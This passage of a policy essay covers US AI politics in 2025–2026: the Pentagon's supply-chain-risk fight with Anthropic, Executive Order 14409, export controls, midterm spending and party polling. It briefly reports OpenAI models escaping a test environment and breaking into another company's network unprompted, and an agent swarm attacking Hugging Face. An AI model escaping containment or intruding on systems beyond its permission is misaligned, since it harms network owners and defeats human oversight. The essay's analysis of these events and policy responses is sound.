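The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later declared that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials phone the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If so, a commander might reasonably object to waiting for the company's answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. The policy was also only a contractual promise, and Anthropic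 had no technical means to enforce it.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Republicans had objected when Biden used the same Act to ask developers for test results. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that his company could not "in good conscience" agree.

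### What officials meant by "woke"

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the country would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights. He called Anthropic's people "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, of "corporate virtue-signaling" and of putting "Silicon Valley ideology" above American lives. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

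Both men were objecting to Anthropic's terms of service. Neither mentioned chatbot answers, diversity, discrimination or misinformation, which is what "woke AI" had meant in Trump's order seven months earlier. They didn't mention pathogens or loss of human control either. Hegseth came closest with his phrase about effective altruism, a movement known for its concern with catastrophic risk, but he used it to mock the company's motives rather than to dispute a forecast. Amodei didn't call for a slowdown in AI development until September 2026, so the "woke" label can't have been a response to that.

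Officials had therefore attached partisan labels to all three of the company's positions, though not at the same time. In October 2025 "woke AI" referred to Claude's answers, while Sacks and Krishnan attacked the warnings of catastrophe and the laws based on them as fear-mongering by allies of the left. In February 2026 "woke" and "radical left" referred to the limits on use. The labels fit the limit on monitoring Americans poorly, because Republicans had spent years objecting to federal agencies that monitored Americans' posts, and Hageman's bill would punish officials who use AI prompts to monitor lawful speech. By February "woke" seems to have meant little more than opposition to the administration.

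The company's political connections probably contributed. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* links to another Fox story under a headline about Anthropic's "Democratic ties". In a leaked message to staff, Amodei said the Pentagon was hostile because the company hadn't supported Trump, had supported AI regulation, and had kept its limits. He had a stake in the dispute and wrote in anger on the day of the break, but the second reason matches what Sacks had said in October.

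Groups with differing politics supported Anthropic in court. Lukianoff's free-speech group, which had warned Congress about AI regulation in 2024, filed a brief on the company's side with the libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. A taxpayers' group and retired military officers also filed in support of Anthropic. A senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed a brief supporting the government. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the docket under *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

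### Two statutes and two courts

The Pentagon made the formal designation in early March under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. The first law, from 2010, defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's instructions under that law had described the threat as foreign intelligence, terrorists or other hostile elements. The second is a procurement statute that Congress passed in 2018. Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington that the case there concerned this second law.

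Lin's case covered the 2010 law and the two social media posts. She suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The only written justification for them was a four-page memo in which Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But the company had no access to a model once it was running on military systems, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

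Lin found that this was retaliation for protected speech. She noted that the government was still working with the company on Mythos, a new model, and that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, after the designation, to say they were "very close" to a deal. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier but couldn't impose sweeping penalties on a critic.

The Washington court, however, refused in April to suspend the designation while it heard the case, because it was reluctant to manage military purchasing "during an active military conflict". At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that if Claude didn't meet the Pentagon's needs, the Pentagon could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

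On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The court found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether the company met the statute's definition of a risk.

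Katsas's reasoning is somewhat persuasive even after Lin's findings. Anthropic trains values into Claude before delivery, and a customer can't identify them by inspecting the weights. A company with firm views about autonomous weapons could in principle produce a model that operates them badly. But the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and Lin saw no sign that Anthropic had ever done this. The same suspicion could apply to any developer that trains a model to refuse requests.

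The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. Lin ruled against the wider bans, which covered the rest of the government and contractors' unrelated business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, while his lawyers were defending the designation, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a process for testing frontier models before their release. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not name what prompted it, but Mythos was most likely the cause. On 7 April, after briefing senior officials on what the model could do, Anthropic had announced a programme to use it for cyber defence. Ten days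 later Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss collaboration, and news reports around that time described the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA starting to use Mythos.

Most of the order is about defending computer systems. Trump told agencies to protect their networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for finding security flaws. Under Section 3, the NSA and other agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' abilities in cyberattack and defence. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

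The scheme is voluntary, and Trump wrote that nothing in the section authorises a licensing or preclearance requirement. The doubts House Republicans raised in December 2024 about "voluntary" requests apply equally to this scheme. Their warning about gatekeepers of speech applies less, because the test covers only cyber abilities. CISA, which Cruz's committee had accused of policing thought, again has a narrow security task.

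The word "safety" doesn't appear in the order. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) likewise presents the order as a matter of innovation and cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that some of the order's tasks were similar to those in Biden's 2023 order and described an apparent shift in federal policy from "AI safety" to "AI security".

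The change was partly one of vocabulary, since the AI Safety Institute had also examined powerful models before their release. But Biden's reporting duty was compulsory and also covered biological weapons and models that evade human control, which the new test leaves out. The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum saying that AI adopted by national security agencies should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". People who worry about loss of control would ask for much the same, though the memorandum covers only the government's own systems.

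### The June directive and the senators' letter

The administration soon claimed a much stronger power than the one in the order. On 12 June, ten days after Trump had disclaimed any preclearance requirement, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive relied on a rarely used export-control authority and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. Officials cited a national security concern that they later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards.

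Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after discussions with the administration. The administration had taken two leading American models off the market for more than two weeks. Biden's order, which it had revoked as a burden on innovation, had never allowed officials to stop anyone using a model.

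Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to six senior officials about this on 3 August, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They accepted that the security concern may have been real, but objected that nobody could predict when the government would cut off a model, and that this uncertainty might push customers towards Chinese models. They also cited an incident in July, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. They wrote that the government could not "be passive" about such abilities.

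The Democratic senators asked the Republican administration which laws it was relying on, how its actions fitted with Executive Order 14409, and how a company could contest a decision. In one of their nine questions, which was about jawboning, they asked about changes that officials had requested to a model, "formally or informally", while an export control was possible.

They wanted Congress to write the rules into law. They supported action against misuse by criminals and adversaries, and against "risks posed by misalignment in the models themselves", meaning models that act against their designers' intentions. They didn't mention equity, discrimination or misinformation in their letter.

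## September to December 2026: catastrophic risk becomes an election issue

On 8 September 2026, eight weeks before the midterm elections, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning as a researcher at Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, was worried about unsafe development and about people underestimating the technology (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). His posts, which accused the companies of gambling with people's lives, reached 100 million people (Associated Press, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

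Four days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. He argued that AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He also cited the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He feared such a swarm could take over "the entire internet" within six to twelve months, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that weekend, and leaders at Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also supported slowing down.

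A year earlier, David Sacks had described such warnings as Anthropic's own strategy. That was harder to claim now that Anthropic's main competitors were giving the same warnings, though people who already distrusted the industry could suspect the companies of acting together.

### Trump calls the warnings a hoax

In Ireland that Sunday, Trump blamed "a lot of negative forces" for raising things that he said wouldn't happen. On Monday, 14 September, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" on Truth Social and likened it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also accused Democrats of stoking the panic. But the warnings that started the argument had come from people who ran AI companies or had worked for them.

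House Speaker Mike Johnson was more cautious at first. He told NBC on Sunday that he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", and that he wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies to meet. By Tuesday he was saying that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that the companies could "self-police". The House then left for six weeks, until after the election.

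Democratic leaders wanted Congress to act but hadn't agreed on what it should do. Hakeem Jeffries, the House minority leader, called House Democrats together to discuss it, and Barack Obama privately urged the party to make AI a priority, according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026).

### China, motives, disbelief and "woke globalists"

Republican opponents of new rules gave several reasons, some of which conflict. The most substantial is competition with China. Johnson said a moratorium would cost the United States its "edge", and Trump wrote that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, the United States would lose some of its lead, and a Chinese company might build the dangerous system anyway. Altman's answer was international coordination, and he said the companies would need the government's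 help with it. Trump claimed that China's president had "just announced" he would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) points out that Trump didn't say where.

The China argument is also weaker against testing than against a moratorium, because a company can let government experts examine a model without stopping work on the next one.

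Other Republicans distrusted the companies' motives. Sacks, by then Trump's former AI czar, told companies that if they thought the frontier was moving too fast, they should slow themselves down and leave their competitors alone. He had also described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the election and to the growing threat from open-source AI. In October, *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026), in the conservative Washington Examiner, reported that critics believed the safety campaign was meant to sideline companies that favour more open models.

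Sacks's challenge is partly fair, because Altman wrote that competitive pressure didn't justify recklessness. But a company that slows down alone loses customers without making its competitors' models safer, which is the usual argument for a rule that applies to everyone. Trump's version of the objection also undercuts Sacks's. Trump asked why business leaders would want regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and rules that ruined the companies would be a poor way to protect their profits.

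Trump's main objection was that he didn't believe in the danger. He phoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, during an interview at a technology conference, and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over". Huang also thinks people exaggerate the risks, though a slowdown would hurt his company's chip sales. Yet Trump also implied that AI companies could do something dangerous when he wrote that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

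The charge of wokeness came from George Rasley, the editor of the website Conservative HQ. He was writing about METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that, by his account, Amodei wanted as a watchdog. In *Don't Put These Woke Globalists In Charge Of American Artificial Intelligence*, he called its members globalists who believed in "open borders, genderless pronouns" and effective altruism. He also pointed to conflicts of interest between METR and Anthropic, which are a better reason to doubt a watchdog than its members' opinions on pronouns, which have no bearing on whether a model is dangerous.

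Rasley didn't think the danger was a hoax. He reported OpenAI's latest disclosures of misbehaving models at some length, and wrote that he would see AI as less of a threat if a model had the Bible and the Constitution among its highest values. He objected to the people who would control AI. Lukianoff had made a similar objection in 2024, but he wanted many developers, while Rasley wanted models with different values.

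Apart from articles like Rasley's, the September argument had little to do with bias or censorship. In their reported statements, Trump, Johnson and Sacks discussed China, the companies' motives and whether the danger was real. They did not mention the Gemini pictures, equity rules or content moderation, which had been the main examples in 2024. On the day of Trump's posts, the Washington Examiner likewise reported that he dismissed the concerns as fearmongering (Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*).

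The argument was still partisan. Trump listed AI risk with the Russia investigation and blamed Democrats for it, giving his voters a party signal as clear as the word "woke". A Republican could now reject safety rules out of loyalty to Trump, even without a view on chatbots.

### Republicans who wanted rules

Senate Republicans were divided. Josh Hawley, who had proposed licensing advanced models in 2023, was investigating AI's "existential risk". He and Richard Blumenthal also had a bill for an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI and assess dangers including loss of control. In mid-September they asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that recent attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the threat and that industry-led evaluations weren't enough (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley avoided attacking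 the administration. He said it was good that it was already doing some of this testing informally, and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

The bill with the most powerful supporters was still a draft. John Thune, now the Senate majority leader, was negotiating it with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, building on the bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in 2024. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, and Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, described the main ideas:

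- Developers would have a "duty of care", meaning that they would have to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic risks.
- The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking those steps, and could send government auditors to test its products.
- The government could try to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge this in federal court.
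- States could not enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have, and Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". But even a weak version would go further than Biden's reporting duty. Cruz had attacked that duty in 2024 as speech control and dismissed existential dangers. He may have changed his mind after the summer's incidents, and he may also have seen a chance to override state laws, as Trump had wanted to do since 2025. Thune told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the more consequential threats without hurting the country's position in the AI race.

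Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said that Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, disagreed with Trump's use of the word "hoax" but wanted industry to write the first rules, some of which Congress could then turn into law. Rogers still needed Trump's voters and Tillis did not, so Rogers's statement is better evidence that a Republican could take this position in public.

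Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, both spoke on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington held by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes the event as a sign of real appetite for confronting the industry, but with no clear route to action. Bannon had no vote in Congress, and he and Sanders had not endorsed a common bill.

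A letter to Senate leaders the next day was more specific. Its signers ranged from the progressive consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked for safety standards written by the government rather than the companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go beyond the federal rules (ARI 2026). They did not mention bias, equity or misinformation. But their demand on state rules conflicted with the Senate draft, since Thune's group was considering limits on state laws.

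### Divisions among Democrats

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed the most drastic bill. It would ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), pause the development of advanced AI and set prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. Casar told the conference that the answer was to ban systems "too powerful for humans to control", and the audience applauded loudly. He and Sanders introduced the bill later in September. In November the libertarian magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists, because it also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits.

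Other Democrats preferred narrower measures. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for a bipartisan Senate committee with subpoena power. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews. In the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed requiring a "kill switch" in powerful models and allowing the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown.

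The sharpest practical disagreement was over state laws. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had written the Frontier Act with Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led the House task force. It would require large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, but would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that some Democrats and safety advocates disliked it for that reason, although Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, who was not part of Thune's negotiations, also opposed overriding the states if the federal standard was too weak.

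By September 2026 Democrats were arguing about how strictly to control dangerous models, and none of these proposals was mainly about discrimination or misinformation. Two years earlier, Zoe Lofgren had opposed California's SB 1047 partly because it neglected both. This change in focus gave Republicans who feared a return of Biden's equity programme much less to object to.

### Who paid for the midterm campaigns

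*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide by the head of the Higher Ground Institute, reports that political committees focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the midterms, of which the industry side spent $27.9 million. The industry's main network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single federal law in place of state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Earlier in the year, the network had spent millions to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who supported state AI laws.

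The remaining $44.4 million came from two kinds of committee that favour stricter rules. The Public First network, to which Anthropic gave $40 million through a non-profit, is mainly concerned with catastrophic risk. It deliberately supported both parties, through one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. Anthropic's spending this much to elect supporters of regulation is unlikely to reassure people who already suspect it of regulatory capture.

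Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, were more concerned with who controls AI, and campaigned mostly against Republicans. Rob Flaherty, one of Tomorrow Together's leaders, worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign and was the White House official whose angry messages to Facebook featured in *Murthy*. His involvement could be seen as a link between the old fight over content moderation and the new campaign against AI companies, although his group was campaigning about corporate power rather than misinformation.

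### Why the results are hard to read

The Democrats backed by Public First won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and will now represent San Francisco in Congress. Most of the Republicans it backed lost. The only Republican winner Gage names is Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. The table counts only the candidates she mentions, so it leaves out the safe seats where Leading the Future also had winners.

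| Committee | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Public First (safety) | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Leading the Future (industry) | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future (industry) | none named | 0 won, 3 lost |

Every Democrat in the table won, and ten of the eleven Republicans lost, regardless of which side of the AI debate funded them. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so a candidate's party predicts these results far better than the source of the money does. The usual pairing was reversed in Florida's 25th district, where Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by the industry network, beat Scott Singer, a Republican supported by the safety network.

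Rogers's defeat in Michigan is just as hard to interpret. He had called for slower development, but Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group, spent about $1 million to help him, so his loss could be evidence against either position or neither.

The two groups that campaigned against candidates had eleven targets between them, all of whom lost. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the eleven targets were ten people, and nine of those were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. The losses alone therefore don't show whether the groups' money mattered. Finding that out would require comparing the targeted candidates with similar Republicans whom nobody targeted.

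Catastrophic risk was also only one of voters' concerns about AI. Local voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but people can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without fearing a rogue model. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), AI was rarely the main subject of the national campaign. It had become an election issue in that candidates took positions on it and donors spent heavily, but the results don't show that voters chose between the parties because of it.

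### Where the bills stood in early December

None of the main bills had become law by early December. Thune had warned in September that his bill might not gain any support, and his deputy, John Barrasso, saw no version ready for a vote. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The senators had disagreed about how far the bill should go (Gold (2026), *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*), and they don't appear to have introduced one since.

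Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, the Frontier Act and the kill-switch bill had reached Congress, but in September none had enough support for a floor vote, and there is no sign that any got one later. The same was true of the Sanders and Casar bill. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again demanded a pause, Newsweek reported.

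All these bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. Cantwell would normally take over the Commerce Committee from Cruz, which should help independent testing and make it harder to override state laws. But Democrats will still need Republicans such as Hawley to reach 60 votes in the Senate. Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. He can veto bills until January 2029, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

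## What voters of each party think, and whether partisan campaigning divides them

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The poll began ten days after Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and ended on 28 September 2026. Democrats were much more likely to think AI was developing too fast (76%), but most Republicans (54%) agreed, even though Trump didn't want to slow it down. About eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties.

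### Extinction, rules and China

*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reported that 63% of respondents to a mid-September Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Politico also asked what people would do if they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Of more than 2,000 adults, 62% said they would stop and hope that other labs did too, including 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans. The question told people to assume that the warning signs had already appeared, so the answers don't establish the claim in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI* (Wilkins, 2026) that most people would end the whole AI build-out if they could.

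Answers about extinction depend heavily on wording. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June thought AI was *likely* to drive humanity extinct. Someone who puts the odds at one in ten could, without contradiction, consider extinction a real possibility and still answer that it's unlikely.

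In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI might threaten human survival. But when asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The Trump administration had kept some testing for misuse while saying little about loss of control, so its priorities were closer to the public's than its critics might expect.

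The parties differ more over how serious the risks are. On 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called them "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

Most Democrats and most Republicans support rules for AI safety. In a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, published in September 2025, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. The Project is a non-profit concerned with American competitiveness, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate public support for slower development. A year later, four in five Americans again put safety and data security first, according to a summary of NPR's reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026). The results were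 reported just after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, but Gallup had interviewed 3,152 adults for the 2026 study in June (*SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026)).

Other pollsters got similar answers. In May 2026, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans told Fox News (2026) that protecting the public interest should come before innovation. That month, Politico's *Poll* (2026) reported that only 13% of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. Trump's campaign against state AI laws also had little support. Just 16% of likely voters, and 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. The institute campaigns for AI safeguards, so its choice of questions may be slanted, but its results are in line with the others.

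The parties were further apart when pollsters asked about the government's record. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. According to ScienceBlog, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans held this view.

Answers are least consistent on questions about China. In December 2025, eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid development to keep the country ahead of rivals like China (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*). The following April, the polling firm Change Research told 2,702 registered voters that stricter regulation might make the United States lose its lead, and a majority still preferred the stricter rules (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

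Respondents to Politico's September poll, however, were split on whether it was acceptable to slow AI development and perhaps fall behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. In the Associated Press poll, Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to give high priority to competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

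Many voters may doubt that the United States leads China in AI. In June 2026 only 17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats told Pew Research Center (2026) that the country was ahead, and more people in each party thought China was. The parties disagree more clearly about working with other countries on AI regulation, Sam Altman's answer to the China problem. About six in ten Democrats in the May Fox News poll wanted the United States to coordinate with others, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

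The table ranks the main questions by the size of the party gap. It includes a mid-September poll of likely voters, described below.

| Question and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious (September 2026) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (February–March 2026) | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (September 2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
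| Would stop work on AI at signs it could destroy humanity (September 2026) | 66% | 55% | 11 |
| Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly (2025) | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Safety matters more than innovation (September 2026) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Public interest should come before innovation (May 2026) | 83% | 77% | 6 |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans is widest when people judge how things are going and narrowest when they choose what should take priority. One likely reason is that saying in 2026 that AI was moving too fast, or that the government had done too little about it, partly meant criticising Trump. Many Republicans would be less willing than Democrats to do that, even if both wanted much the same rules.

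### Has the gap grown?

The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In 2021, 37% were more concerned (*Views of AI's impact on society and human abilities*). The figure was still 38% in December 2022, the month after ChatGPT came out, but reached 52% by August 2023 (America's New Majority Project's *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise*). In 2025 it was 50%. Nearly all of the increase therefore came before Biden signed his executive order on AI, when neither party's leaders had given their voters much indication of what to think about the issue. These figures cover all adults, though, so they don't show whether Democrats' and Republicans' views diverged.

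Before the 2024 election, Republican voters were, if anything, more cautious about AI than Democrats. In an AI Policy Institute poll reported in Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*, 80% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought US policy should prevent AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities.

Trump's return to office in January 2025 doesn't seem to have divided voters on AI in general. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue", much as they had found in 2022. Supporters of the two parties did differ in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

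Opinions of the government changed more. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, the reverse of the earlier pattern. This kind of trust tends to depend on who is president, and it can fall among people who still want regulation.

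There is better evidence that the gap grew during 2026. YouGov asked twice that summer whether AI was advancing too quickly. Around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said it was (YouGov, 2026). In late July, 68% and 56% did, so the gap had grown from five points to twelve. But if each poll reached about 500 people from each party, the gap could change by up to nine points by chance, so this seven-point increase may not reflect a real change in opinion.

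By late September the gap between the parties in the Associated Press poll was 22 points, which is much harder to put down to chance. But the pollsters worded the question differently, and few if any respondents gave no opinion, compared with about one in ten in YouGov's July poll. Taking the figures at face value, the Republican share had hardly changed since July (from 56% to 54%), while the Democratic share had risen from 68% to 76%. One would expect a larger Republican drop if Trump's "hoax" posts had made his voters less worried. Democrats apparently became more worried after the warnings from Coxon and Amodei, and the posts may still have kept Republicans from doing the same.

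Questioning the same people again would be a better way to find out. Annenberg's researchers re-interviewed 1,241 of their respondents in June and July 2026, so a third round would show how individual Republicans and Democrats responded to the events of September.

### How to test a party cue

Polls like these can't show whether voters change their minds because of who supports a policy. A survey experiment can. Suppose a pollster describes one rule to 3,000 people: developers must let government experts test their most powerful models for knowledge of biological weapons before release. A random third of the respondents see only the rule. Another third read that Democrats in Congress proposed it, and the rest read that Republicans did. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

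| Sponsor named in the question | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 75% |
| Democrats | 86% | 60% |
| Republicans | 76% | 80% |

Respondents saw a version chosen at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. The Democratic label therefore lowered Republican support by 15 points, from 75% to 60%, and widened the party gap from 7 points to 26, although the rule was the same in both versions. With 400 Republicans in each group, the 15-point estimate would be uncertain by about six points either way.

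The same design can test the effect of wording. A pollster could describe the examination as a "safety" test to some people and a "security" test to others, or add that it also covers "bias". If Republican support fell only when the description mentioned bias, that would be good evidence that combining safety with bias had reduced support for safety policy.

None of the polls above varied the sponsor in this way. A less direct comparison comes from a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on 15 and 16 September, just after Trump's "hoax" post. In *Trump and AI* (2026), 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans prioritized safety over innovation in AI. They were much further apart on Trump's handling of AI policy, which 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved of. Respondents answered two questions about Trump before the one about safety, so the Republicans who chose safety did so with him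 already in mind.

Many Republican respondents may not have known Trump's position on AI. Among Republicans in the poll, 42% weren't sure whether they approved of his AI policy, and 28% thought he put safety ahead of innovation. His position can't influence people who don't know it, so Republican opinion could still change if his opposition to new rules became as familiar as his views on immigration.

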